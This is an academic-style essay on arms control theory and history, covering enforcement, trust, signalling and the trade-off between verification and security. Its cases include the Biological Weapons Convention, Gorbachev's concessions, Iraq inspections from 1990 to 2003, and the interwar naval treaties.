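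Some deep agreements seem to have worked without formal penalties, including the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles and the first START treaty, which cut strategic warheads by about 40%. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet political system was changing so much that its earlier plans don't reliably show what it would have built without the treaties. That is plausible for START, signed a few months before the Soviet Union dissolved. But this answer makes their theory hard to test, because a defender can explain away any deep agreement that states keep by saying their aims had changed. The 1987 treaty eventually failed when the United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it.

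Shallow agreements can still be useful. In *Mitigating Miscalculation*, Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026) found that modest launch-notification agreements have lasted, while broad and intrusive systems have often failed. Downs and colleagues object only to treating the good record of easy agreements as evidence that states would keep difficult ones without stronger enforcement.

### Violations without bad intent

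*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) had offered a different account of why states usually keep their treaties. A treaty already reflects the interests of the states that negotiated it. Reconsidering every obligation each year takes governments a lot of time and effort, so officials tend to follow the rule, and anyone who proposes an outright violation has to persuade the rest of the bureaucracy. States also feel some obligation to keep promises they drafted so carefully.

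On this view, most violations are not deliberate. The treaty may be ambiguous, the government may lack the money or administrative capacity to carry it out, or social and economic conditions may have changed. The remedies are clearer procedures for settling disputes, technical and financial help, and more transparency. Punishment would be expensive and would often not address the cause.

These explanations apply to part of the naval treaty's record. The treaty didn't define terms such as "naval base" and "fortification", so some disputes over Japan's Pacific islands may have been honest. But neither ambiguity nor a lack of money explains why a navy would add thousands of tons to a ship.

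Chayes and Chayes also concede that nobody can measure the general level of compliance. They ask how a scorekeeper should weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They assume that states tend to comply, and they justify this assumption by its usefulness for improving treaties. The assumption is sensible for designing help for a poor government that cannot meet a pollution target, but it gives little protection against a rival that sees a chance of breakout.

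The two sides are closer than they first appear. Chayes and Chayes expect governments to settle for looser commitments when they doubt that others would keep strict ones, which is the selection effect that worries Downs and colleagues. Chayes and Chayes also argue that the United States would have reacted with far more hostility to Soviet missile defences built in breach of the 1972 treaty than to the same defences without a treaty. Fear of such a reaction deters cheating, so an agreement without written penalties may still depend on enforcement.

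Oil pollution from tankers shows how hard it is to separate the two explanations. From 1954 to 1978, treaty rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit. Governments then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks and allowed ports to detain ships without the right certificate, a delay that cost an operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect. Downs and colleagues credit the penalty for this, but inspectors can also see a ballast tank far more easily than a discharge in mid-ocean.

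### Why a long future can delay agreement

Patience makes cheating easier to deter, but Fearon shows why patient states may also take longer to reach an agreement. States have to choose an agreement before they can enforce it, and the longer they expect it to last, the more each gains from getting its preferred terms.

In the yearly game above, raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the detection chance needed from 11% to 1%. But it also raises the value of an extra 0.1 a year from 1 to 10, so a state has more reason to fight over it, and waiting another year is a smaller loss relative to the gain.

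Fearon models the negotiation as a war of attrition. The two states prefer different deals, and both would rather have either deal than none, but each holds out hoping the other will concede. In one example, each state's preferred deal is worth 20% more to it than the other deal, measured against having no agreement, and both states discount the future by 10% a year. In the least efficient equilibrium, the states wait an average of one year and have a 63% chance of agreeing within that time. By his formula, halving the discount rate doubles the average wait.

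The result depends partly on the assumption that only two deals are possible. If states can offer compromises, some bargaining models predict immediate agreement, while others still predict long delays when each side is unsure how much the other needs a deal. Fearon concludes that theory gives no clear answer.

In Fearon's model, the two states delay only because each holds out for the deal it prefers. Either deal would safely benefit both, so fear of relative gains plays no part in the delay.

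Fearon's main case is the early Cold War. American officials in the 1950s said they could not check disarmament without inspectors on Soviet soil, which Moscow refused to allow. This concern was partly genuine, but John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, wrote in 1955 that the Soviet economy could not keep up with American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give away the bargaining power this brought. He thought the arms race was costly but expected the Soviets to tire of it first, so better monitoring alone would not have changed his mind. Fearon uses the case against Downs and colleagues, who did not show that leaders believed they were giving up valuable deep agreements because they could not enforce them.

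Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, sees similar calculations today. American officials would not want to make concessions that helped Russia win in Ukraine in exchange for a nuclear agreement, while some Russian officials would rather withhold arms control as leverage for talks about the war. If a government seems eager for limits, its rival may demand more in return.

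The record of negotiations is a poor guide to whether disagreement over terms or fear of cheating is the greater obstacle. States have little reason to bargain seriously over a deal that neither expects to be able to enforce. Historians who study negotiations therefore find much argument over terms and little about cheating, partly because governments never began talks when cheating looked unstoppable.

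### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It forbids members from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no system of inspections. A member that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and expanded its biological weapons programme at about the same time. Much of the work took place under Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation founded in the early 1970s that also made medicines and vaccines. Estimates of the programme's size depend heavily on former insiders, who described tens of thousands of staff at dozens of sites. The staff worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

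In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The United States raised the outbreak with Moscow in 1980. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and American officials had no right to go and check. Firmer evidence of a Soviet biological weapons programme came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme that year.

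Pasechnik defected 14 years after the convention entered into force. If detection took 14 years on average, the chance of detection would be about 7% a year, which is too low to deter cheating in the repeated game. A single case cannot establish that rate, and the game's payoffs are invented. But a treaty that left detection mostly to accidents and defectors was clearly a weak deterrent.

The Reagan administration also damaged American credibility in the 1980s when it accused the Soviet Union and its proxies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Roberts reports that the evidence failed to persuade many American allies, who came to doubt that Washington could be trusted on such matters. The Soviet Union was violating the convention throughout, on a scale that few outsiders suspected.

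After Pasechnik's defection, Britain and the United States pressed Mikhail Gorbachev mostly in private. They were also negotiating large cuts in nuclear and conventional forces with him, a competing priority of the kind Iklé thought would weaken a response. American and British experts visited several Biopreparat sites in January 1991. In September 1992 the two countries and Russia agreed on a series of mutual visits, but the process faded in the mid-1990s before foreign experts gained access to the Russian military's own biological sites.

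Chayes and Chayes's explanations do not fit the Soviet case well. Roberts notes that the line between permitted defensive research and forbidden offensive work is unclear, which gave the Soviets an excuse. But the Soviet government hid weapons production inside a civilian organisation, which shows that it understood its obligations.

The convention also shows that an agreement can require little of one state and much of another. President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969, so the United States gave up little that it still wanted when it signed in 1972. To comply, the Soviet Union would have had to give up a programme that its leaders were preparing to enlarge.

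This difference made punishment harder. The grim trigger requires the victim to resume arming, and it works in the prisoner's dilemma because a state facing an armed rival does better by arming than by holding back. The United States had a large nuclear arsenal to deter a biological attack and saw little use for germ weapons of its own, so a threat to resume making them would not have been very believable. The United States could have imposed other penalties, such as delaying agreements that Moscow wanted, but it wanted many of those agreements too.

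The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 was much easier to enforce. Each superpower could detect the other's atmospheric nuclear tests without inspectors, and Fearon calls the treaty straightforwardly self-enforcing because either could have resumed atmospheric testing if the other did. Both kept testing underground, so they still had the scientists and equipment they would have needed to resume.

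## Distrust: not knowing what the other side wants

In the repeated game, each state knew what the other stood to gain from every outcome, but real governments have to guess. A rival that promises to hold back may be content with mutual restraint, or may hope to arm while the other side keeps its word. A state distrusts its rival when it thinks the rival is unlikely to prefer mutual restraint to exploiting the other side's restraint.

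Distrust differs from a real conflict of aims. In the case of Arland and Besk's expensive missile, doubt alone could wreck a ban that both states preferred. If Besk had actually wanted Arland's coast, Arland would have been right to build the missile.

Distrust also differs from not being able to see what a rival is doing. Satellites might show Arland that Besk has built nothing this year without showing whether it wants to build next year. States that trust each other may not mind seeing each other arm. After Hitler came to power, for example, Britain and France each felt safer when the other armed.

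### The security dilemma

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) starts from Rousseau's stag hunt. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag, which each of them wants most. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Unlike a player in the prisoner's dilemma, a hunter gains nothing by deserting companions who stay. He leaves only if he expects somebody else to leave, perhaps because that person misunderstands the plan or doubts a third hunter. If he voices his suspicion, he gives the others a reason to doubt him.

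A British army memorandum of 1903 shows how easily planners can overlook mutual restraint. It compared three outcomes for a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan: Britain builds alone, Russia builds alone, or both build. Building looked better than letting Russia build alone. The memorandum left out a fourth outcome, in which neither country built and both saved the money.

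States also face a problem that the hunters do not, called the security dilemma. Many of the things a state does for its own safety make other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could raid any coast and cut off any country's trade. When Germany began building a powerful fleet before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, complained that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. He was right about Berlin, but the British navy could still threaten Germany's colonies and merchant ships in any quarrel.

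Jervis thinks the dilemma is worse when leaders do not understand it. In 1949 US Secretary of State Dean Acheson assured the Senate that only a nation planning aggression had reason to fear the NATO treaty. A government that reasons this way will take a rival's alarm as evidence of the rival's bad intentions. Leaders can also make the opposite mistake. The British government of the 1930s was so anxious to avoid a needless conflict that it treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances.

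### Offence and defence

Jervis argues that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether it is easier to attack or to defend, and on whether states can tell offensive forces from defensive ones.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offensive and defensive forces look alike | Arms races are likely, and both sides have reason to strike first | States alarm each other, but both can be fairly safe |
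| Offensive and defensive forces look different | Peaceful states can show their aims, but aggression may still pay | Peaceful states can be safe without alarming anyone |

The balance between attack and defence affects how far an arms race goes. Suppose each state can offset a dollar of its rival's spending with 50 cents. If one adds $10 billion, the other adds $5 billion, the first responds with $2.5 billion, and their combined increase never exceeds $20 billion. If offsetting a dollar costs $1.20, each response is bigger than the last and spending keeps rising.

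Leaders' beliefs about the balance between attack and defence matter as much as the facts. Before 1914 most European governments thought that attackers would win quickly, so they armed heavily and hurried to mobilise. Trenches and machine guns then gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argues that if the armies had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory.

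When states can tell offensive forces from defensive ones, a peaceful state can buy only defensive forces, and its rival will have some warning if it turns aggressive. But nuclear missiles in land silos could destroy cities in retaliation or the other side's silos in a first strike, so a rival could learn little about a state's aims from a large force of them. Missiles on submarines seemed more purely retaliatory in 1978, because they were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets and could not hunt other submarines. The American Trident II missile, which entered service in 1990, was accurate enough to threaten silos, so a distinction that a treaty relies on may not last.

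### How much trust restraint requires

Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, turned these ideas into a model of trust, which he developed in a 2005 book. In the model, each state is either cooperative and likes mutual restraint best, or an exploiter that would rather arm while its rival holds back. Each knows its own type but not the other's. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, explain that trust in this model is the probability a state assigns to its rival being cooperative.

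Some invented numbers show how much trust a state needs. For a cooperative state, mutual restraint is worth 4, exploiting a restrained rival 3, mutual arming 0, and being exploited −6. If *p* is the chance that the rival restrains itself, restraint is the better choice when

4*p* − 6(1 − *p*) ≥ 3*p*

which means that *p* must be at least 6/7, or about 86%. A state that is 80% sure of its rival will therefore arm, even though it wants cooperation and thinks that it will probably get it. Its rival may be just as cooperative and just as unsure, in which case both arm and get 0 instead of 4.

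If the loss from being exploited is only 1, the threshold for *p* falls to 1/2. In general, for a loss of *s*, the threshold is *s*/(*s* + 1). The loss matters because a state that can survive being cheated has time to wait and see. American officials disagreed about how large this loss would be before the United States developed the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country could tolerate a Soviet lead, while its advocates thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly bring catastrophe.

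Agreements therefore need less trust when a betrayal would do little damage relative to the benefit of restraint. If an agreement is made smaller so that every payoff shrinks to a tenth of its size, the threshold is still 6/7, because the loss from being exploited and the benefit of restraint shrink by the same proportion. A small first agreement can still help if it leads to larger ones, since the state then risks a small loss for the chance of a large later gain.

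### Signals that an exploiter would not send

A small agreement leads to larger ones only if keeping it changes what the two sides believe about each other. Suppose A thinks there is a 30% chance that B is cooperative, and a cooperative B would certainly take some conciliatory step. If an exploiter would take the same step 80% of the time, the step raises A's estimate only to 35%. If an exploiter would take it just 5% of the time, the estimate rises to 90%, which is enough for A to show restraint even at the higher threshold.

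A costly signal is a step that a state seeking to exploit its rival would lose too much by imitating. A leading state's proposal to freeze a technology is a weak signal of good intentions, because an exploitative state in the lead would also want a freeze. This is one reason China is suspicious of American proposals on AI.

Kydd's central result is that cooperative states can reassure each other if they are more willing than exploiters to take risks for mutual cooperation. They usually are, because both types lose the same amount when a rival betrays them, but only an exploiter also gives up something it wanted when it chooses not to exploit its rival.

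The first step has to be the right size. Suppose the two states meet twice, first over a small matter and then at the full stakes used above, and that they restrain themselves the second time only if both did so the first time. An exploiter values exploitation at 4 and mutual restraint at 3, and its other payoffs are the same as a cooperative state's. Let *a* be the size of the first step as a fraction of the full stakes, and let initial trust be 30%.

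If cooperative states restrain themselves in the first round and exploiters arm, a cooperative state can expect 1.2 − 3*a* over both rounds from restraint and 0.9*a* from arming. It restrains itself if *a*, the size of the first step, is no more than 0.308. An exploiter can expect 1.2*a* from arming at once and 1.2 − 3.3*a* from imitating a cooperative state, because imitation lets it exploit a trusting rival in the second round. It imitates if *a* is below 0.267. A step between 0.267 and 0.308 therefore separates the types, since cooperative states restrain themselves and exploiters arm.

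| Initial trust | Smallest first step an exploiter would not imitate | Largest first step a cooperative state would risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 7.3% of full stakes | 7.5% |
| 30% | 26.7% | 30.8% |
| 50% | 57.1% | 80.0% |

The range of suitable signals never closes completely as trust falls. Kydd therefore concluded in his book that cooperative states can find a suitable signal however mistrustful they are at first. This contradicts offensive realists, who hold that states must assume the worst about each other. They had argued that an aggressor would be willing to fake any signal that a frightened state would be willing to send.

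The table also shows why Kydd's conclusion may offer little reassurance in practice. At 10% trust, a government would have to choose a step of almost exactly the right size without knowing its rival's payoffs. Yoder and Haynes tested the model with laboratory players who had similar incentives. As Kydd predicted, players with cooperative payoffs identified each other best at intermediate stakes. But the effect was much smaller than in theory, many pairs of cooperative players still ended up competing, and low initial trust made cooperation considerably harder. Unlike these players, governments have advisers and years to deliberate, but it is not obvious that they would find the right step more easily.

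### Gorbachev's concessions

Kydd applied his theory to Mikhail Gorbachev, who led the Soviet Union from 1985. In an early gesture, Gorbachev halted Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. The Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests, so it gave up little at first by stopping, and the Reagan administration dismissed the offer as propaganda.

The Soviet concessions of 1987 and 1988 were larger. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987, the Soviet Union agreed to destroy about 1,850 missiles, more than twice as many as the United States, and to admit inspectors. In February 1988 Gorbachev announced that Soviet troops would leave Afghanistan, and they began leaving in May. That December, without asking for anything in return, he told the United Nations that he would cut the armed forces by 500,000 and withdraw six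 tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary.

Withdrawing the tanks was probably the clearest signal of peaceful intent, because a Soviet government that hoped to invade or intimidate western Europe would have needed them where they were. The missile treaty was more ambiguous. It also removed American missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory within minutes, so a Soviet government with aggressive aims might have wanted it too.

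American opinion shifted. In Moscow in May 1988, Reagan said that his description of the Soviet Union as an "evil empire" belonged to another era. But after George H. W. Bush became president the following January, his administration spent months reviewing its policy toward the Soviet Union, and some of his advisers suspected that Gorbachev only wanted time to rebuild the Soviet economy.

Their suspicion was reasonable because the Soviet economy was so weak that even an exploiter might have left Afghanistan and shrunk its army to save money. If a trustworthy government was certain to make these concessions and an exploiter had a 50% chance of making them, the concessions should have raised an observer's trust from 30% to only 46%. Gorbachev's decision in 1989 to let the communist governments of eastern Europe fall was much harder to explain as a temporary retreat to recover strength.

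The concessions were also a poor guide to Soviet conduct in other fields. Biopreparat kept developing biological weapons throughout these years, in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union had signed. Americans could correctly infer from the tank withdrawals that Moscow would not invade West Germany, but not that it was keeping its other promises.

The INF Treaty fits Kydd's theory less well than the later events do. The two governments signed it before Soviet troops left Afghanistan and Gorbachev spoke to the United Nations, so it cannot have depended on the trust those steps created.

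### When domestic change opens the way

Vaynman suggests in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) that doubt helped to produce the treaty. Neither side trusted the other, but each had become less certain that the other would cheat. In September 1987 American officials met Reagan in a Miami hotel and argued over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Gorbachev's advisers had been studying Reagan, and in late 1986 they noted his falling popularity, the Iran–Contra scandal and the Republican losses in that year's congressional elections.

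Vaynman argues that agreements become more likely when domestic politics makes a rival harder to predict. A new leader, a change of cabinet or public unrest may or may not change the rival's foreign policy, and outsiders usually cannot tell which at the time. She thinks the possibility of change is enough, even if outsiders do not see a reformer come to power.

When rival states become less sure of how the other side will behave, their response depends on what they believed before. States that expected restraint from each other may have relied on an informal understanding, and they now hedge by signing an agreement with light monitoring, such as an exchange of reports. States that expected each other to cheat had no agreement, and they may now risk one, but only with intensive monitoring.

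The trust threshold can explain both paths. Suppose that being exploited without monitoring means a loss of 6, so restraint requires 86% trust. If trust falls from 90% to 70%, informal restraint is no longer worth the risk, but an agreement with reports that reduce the possible loss to 2 is, because the threshold falls to 67%. Suppose instead that trust rises from 10% to 40%. The state still thinks its rival is probably an exploiter, but inspections that reduce the loss to 0.5 lower the threshold to 33%. An inspected agreement is therefore worth the risk at 40% trust, although it would not have been at 10%.

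Vaynman has catalogued about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, including some that victors imposed on defeated enemies. Besides the INF Treaty, her cases include the 1979 peace treaty between Egypt and Israel, the Lahore Declaration of 1999 and the Iran nuclear deal of 2015. Cabinets change and people protest far more often than rivals sign agreements, so political upheaval can create an opportunity for agreement but does not guarantee one. Jervis pointed out that leaders cannot bind their successors. A change of government that makes a rival look more promising therefore also reminds the other side that the next change may undo whatever the new government signs. The United States, for example, left the Iran deal in 2018 after a change of president.

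### The case that distrust is correct

Kydd and Vaynman both assume that the rival might be cooperative. Trachtenberg (2025), a former Pentagon official, rejects this for China and Russia in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*. He argues that the United States wants to preserve the existing world order, while China and Russia want to replace it and are building up their militaries for that purpose, which arms limits would defeat. He quotes Reagan's remark that the two sides "don't mistrust each other because we're armed; we're armed because we mistrust each other."

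If he is right, American distrust is accurate and no signal will remove it. He still favours regular communication with both countries, although he expects more dialogue to expose further disagreements. He thinks arms control fails between countries that need it and is easy between countries that do not, such as the United States and Britain.

His evidence of Soviet cheating is strong, but his use of the 1972 treaty on missile defences is less persuasive. He points out that the Soviet Union's largest build-up of missiles able to destroy American forces came after the treaty. This counts against the American hope that banning defences would lead the Soviets to build fewer missiles. But the treaty did not limit offensive missiles, so the build-up does not show that limiting them would have been worthless.

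States with incompatible aims can still agree to some arms limits, because even hostile states can save money by competing with fewer missiles. Trachtenberg would need to show that China and Russia expect to gain more from unrestricted building than they would save by accepting limits. Their hostility to the existing order is not enough to show this.

He also assumes, much as Acheson did, that American aims are plain to everyone. Jervis observed that a world power will inevitably be able to harm many other states far more than they can harm it. Chinese and Russian leaders could fear American forces even if Washington wanted only stability. This doesn't show that fear is their only motive, and Britain's experience with Hitler is a reason not to assume it is. A government that sees little chance of cooperation has good reason to insist on limits that would keep it safe even if the other side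 tried to exploit them.

### Monitoring as a substitute for trust

Coe and Vaynman think such limits are possible in principle, because immediate detection and a timely response would make trust unnecessary even if one state wanted to overturn the existing order. In Kydd's model, these conditions reduce the loss from being exploited to zero, so the level of trust a state needs before it will cooperate also falls to zero. A cooperative state can then restrain itself whatever it believes about its rival, and a state that wants to exploit others has no chance to do so.

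This is a good answer to Trachtenberg, but it depends heavily on how the rival can respond to a violation. If a violator can break out faster than its rival can rearm, the rival loses even if it detects the violation promptly, so it again has to estimate the chance that the other side will try. Similarly, Jervis argues that even perfect inspections cannot guarantee that a state will not develop aggressive aims later and acquire the means to pursue them, though inspections can calm present fears and give some warning.

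A state that admits inspectors also has to trust its rival not to use what they learn to plan an attack.

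## Verification and the secrets it exposes

Inspectors who search a military base for banned missiles also learn how well it is guarded and how many of its aircraft can fly. Monitoring means collecting evidence of what the other side does, and verification means judging from that evidence whether it is complying. A state can monitor a rival unilaterally, with satellites and spies, or cooperatively, through inspections and declarations. States check limits in a closed deal by unilateral monitoring alone, while an open deal needs the cooperation of the state being monitored.

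Coe and Vaynman argue that rivals often cannot reach a deal with or without inspections. Inspections would expose too many secrets, and without them, satellites and spies would miss too much. They call this the transparency–security trade-off and regard it as the main obstacle to arms control.

### Who moves, and when

In the model, two states, A and B, dispute something, such as territory, that yields a benefit of 1 in every period. B could build new arms, and A would like to stop it. A moves first in each period and can either offer B a share of the benefit or take a costly action against B, which ends the game. The action could be an invasion, air strikes, sanctions or an arms build-up. The model treats these alike because each is a costly way for A to stop the balance of power from shifting towards B.

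After A makes an offer, B decides whether to admit monitors and whether to accept. Rejection also ends in conflict. If B accepts, it can secretly spend money trying to arm. A successful attempt becomes obvious at once, and A has to offer B more from then on. A failed attempt stays secret unless A's monitoring detects it. Monitors inside B make detection more likely, but they may also help A in a conflict, for instance by finding weak points in B's defences.

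Without a deal, state B tries to arm and state A expects it to. Even though its plans are no secret, B keeps monitors out because letting them in would help A fight. A state that refuses inspectors may therefore be protecting itself rather than hiding a violation.

Under a deal, A gives B a larger share as long as A detects no arming, and punishes B if it detects any, much as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The deal must meet a transparency requirement, meaning that detection is likely enough to deter B from cheating. An open deal must also meet a security requirement, meaning that the monitors don't learn so much that A would rather attack or start an arms race than keep the deal.

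A deal needs inspections that make cheating easy to detect without leaving B exposed. If they left B exposed, B would expect A to exploit them and would refuse. If they missed too much, B would be tempted to arm and A would have no reason to offer it anything.

### The two requirements in numbers

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, so the whole disputed benefit is worth 10 today. Conflict is worth 5.5 to A and 3.5 to B, and it destroys the remaining 1. Each attempt to arm lowers B's payoff by 0.05 and has a 20% chance of success. Once armed, B could expect 8 from conflict.

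Without a deal, conflict starts immediately. B could get 4.96 by trying to arm until it succeeded, and A could get 5.5 from conflict. These total 10.46, but peace would leave only 9.82 to share after B had paid for its arms. A deal would save the 1 unit that conflict destroys, and A could use that saving to reward B for not arming.

For a closed deal, Coe and Vaynman's condition is

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(N − P) − m

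Here δ is the discount factor, λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds, τ is the chance that A detects a failed attempt, and S is the saving from avoiding conflict. N is what B can expect once armed, P is what it gets if A punishes it, and m is the cost of an attempt. The left side is the reward B risks losing, since A withdraws it if B arms successfully or if A detects the attempt. The right side is what B hopes to gain by cheating. With the numbers above, the condition becomes

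0.18 + 0.72τ ≥ 0.76

so τ must be at least 0.81. If A's satellites and spies would detect only 30% of attempts, the left side is 0.40 and a closed deal is impossible.

If B can instead admit inspectors who would learn nothing useful for a conflict, it loses nothing by letting them raise detection to 0.81, so an open deal is possible. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, a deal is always possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. Even if B could arm quickly and A could respond only slowly, a deal with perfect monitoring would leave A no worse off than having no deal. If B armed, A would know immediately and respond at the same speed in either case. If B kept to the deal, both sides would save the cost of arming.

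This conclusion depends on how much B can achieve before A responds. The proof in Coe and Vaynman's appendix assumes that the chance of arming within one period is very small. In the example it is 20%, and if being armed were worth more than 8.78 to B, even certain detection would not deter B. Without a deal, A would act before B's first attempt. Under the deal, A waits for evidence, which gives B one attempt before any response. The result therefore doesn't rule out the danger of breakout when a single undetected step could be decisive.

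Inspectors usually learn something useful, and then the security requirement matters. B can always send them home and begin to arm, which is worth 4.34 to it. A deal must give B at least that much, which leaves at most 5.66 for A. If B's openness raises A's expected value from conflict above 5.66, A will do better by breaking the deal.

Suppose unilateral monitoring gives a 0.3 chance of detection, and each further unit of detection shifts a fixed amount of conflict value from B to A. If that amount is 0.2, raising the chance of detection to 0.83 lifts A's conflict value to only 5.61, so the deal is safe for B. If it is 0.5, the necessary inspections would lift A's conflict value to 5.79, which is too high for the deal to be safe for B.

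| Conflict value shifted to A per unit of extra detection | Lowest detection that deters B | Highest detection B can safely allow | Deal possible? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.81 | 1.00 | Yes |
| 0.20 | 0.83 | 1.00 | Yes |
| 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.92 | Yes |
| 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.82 | No |
| 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.61 | No |

The change comes at a rate of about 0.29. Nothing else about the two states differs between the rows, so a modest increase in what inspectors learn can prevent an agreement. Coe and Vaynman get similar results when both states can arm and both admit inspectors. In that version, a severe trade-off for either state rules out a deal.

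### What inspectors have to see

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on what the treaty limits. To check a ban on producing uranium or plutonium for bombs, inspectors must visit reactors and enrichment plants, which are large and few. A ban on turning that material into weapons is harder to check, because the work is small-scale, quick and easy to disguise as ordinary explosives testing. Inspectors might have to visit many military bases to find it.

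How much a government risks by allowing an inspection also depends on what else is at the site. Coe and Vaynman contrast a country with a free press, where civilian firms own the relevant plants, with one where the army owns them and the government hides its economic troubles and internal quarrels. The second government has much more to lose from the same inspection.

They use this reasoning to explain the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The deal provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Critics called this a loophole. Iran could reasonably fear that visits to the bases would help the United States choose targets, so insisting on them might have prevented a deal. The model shows only that monitoring need not be perfect, not whether the monitoring in this deal was sufficient.

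### Iraq, 1990–2003

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The Arms Control Association notes that the resolution linked the lifting of sanctions to disarmament and put the burden of proof on Iraq. A new UN Special Commission, UNSCOM, inspected the chemical, biological and missile programmes, while the International Atomic Energy Agency dealt with the nuclear one. According to the Arms Control Association's *Disarming Iraq*, the two bodies removed most of Iraq's prohibited capabilities even without its full cooperation.

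Unilateral monitoring had been a poor substitute for inspections. American intelligence had missed how far Iraq's nuclear programme had advanced before the 1991 Gulf War, and Iraq hid much of its biological programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, defected in 1995. Iraq still had the scientists to restart its programmes, and under a deal without intrusive inspections the United States would have had to rely on luck to detect it.

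The inspections that might have reassured Washington threatened Saddam's own safety. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but searching them would also have revealed how he protected himself. The security organisation that concealed the weapons programmes also guarded him. The United States was helping his domestic opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Coe and Vaynman report that almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites connected with his security. In recorded meetings, he and his officials discussed whether agreeing to the inspectors' requests would endanger the regime.

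Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them after sanctions ended. Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspections had not endangered Saddam's regime, Iraq would have accepted them, however intrusive, and there would have been no war in 2003.

This conclusion is too strong. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter that also draws on the captured recordings, argues that Saddam mainly doubted that any amount of cooperation would end the sanctions. In August 1991 he complained to his advisers that he had given up his weapons and received nothing in return, "not even a piece of bread." Secretary of State Madeleine Albright confirmed his suspicion in 1997, when she rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. The chapter also gives weight to Saddam's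 fears for his regime, especially after 1998, when Congress made his removal official American policy.

The model leaves out this doubt by assuming that B knows A will reward compliance. In the worked example, a B that expected no reward would prefer to arm even if detection were certain. Better protection for Saddam's secrets would not have solved that problem.

In *Cheater's Dilemma*, Braut-Hegghammer (2020) describes how both new disclosures and continued denial made it unlikely that sanctions on Iraq would be lifted, while Iraq's leaders struggled to control their own officials. After Kamil defected, Iraq led inspectors to boxes of weapons documents on his chicken farm. The CIA later judged this a genuine attempt to come clean, but at the time it strengthened the Western belief that Iraq was good at deception. Iraq had also secretly destroyed weapons in 1991, along with many of the records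 that could have proved their destruction. Continuous inspections could have shown that Iraq was not building new weapons, but they might not have established what had happened to the old ones.

Even full transparency might not have prevented the war. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) divides scholars into two schools. The security school thinks the Bush administration mainly feared Iraqi weapons and links to terrorists, while the hegemony school thinks it wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. An article on the political science blog Duck of Minerva is close to the security school, arguing that Washington mainly wanted to stop suspected Iraqi nuclear development. Verified disarmament would have removed that motive but done little about a wish for dominance. The disputes over palaces and bodyguards are therefore good evidence that the trade-off obstructed inspections,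 but weaker evidence that it caused the war.

### Warships, armies and aircraft between the wars

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited large warships without inspections. Shipyards took years to build these ships, usually in the open, where spies and journalists could see them. The British Admiralty wrote in 1932 that inspection was "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships or checking the size of their guns. Spies could miss a cruiser that was somewhat over the weight limit, and some navies took advantage of this. But the Admiralty expected a large excess to be noticed.

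The same governments discussed limits on armies and air forces but never agreed on any. They could quickly convert civilian aircraft and factories to military use, and countries with conscription could call up trained men, so a spy who counted soldiers and bombers would learn little about what a country could field in a war. Inspectors could have learned more. The Allies had closely supervised German disarmament after the First World War, and Coe and Vaynman find that Britain and France thought this supervision had worked. France insisted on inspections in any wider agreement on air or ground forces.

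Britain resisted inspections because they would have revealed how little war material it had. The Admiralty admitted that some stocks were dangerously low, which was acceptable only while other countries did not know. The navy minister called this "the bareness of the cupboard." Ministers worried especially about France finding out, because Britain had promised in the Locarno treaty of 1925 to help defend it against a German attack. American officials similarly worried that inspections might show Japan how weakly the United States defended the Philippines.

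The American fear fits the model well, but the British one less neatly. In the model, the monitor uses what it learns against the state it inspects, whereas Britain feared losing an ally's confidence. Britain could also have removed the embarrassment by acquiring what it lacked, though that would have meant spending the money it hoped to save.

Coe and Vaynman find little evidence in the British and American records they examined that governments limited ships because they saw them as offensive weapons. Each country tended to argue that the weapons it relied on most were defensive.

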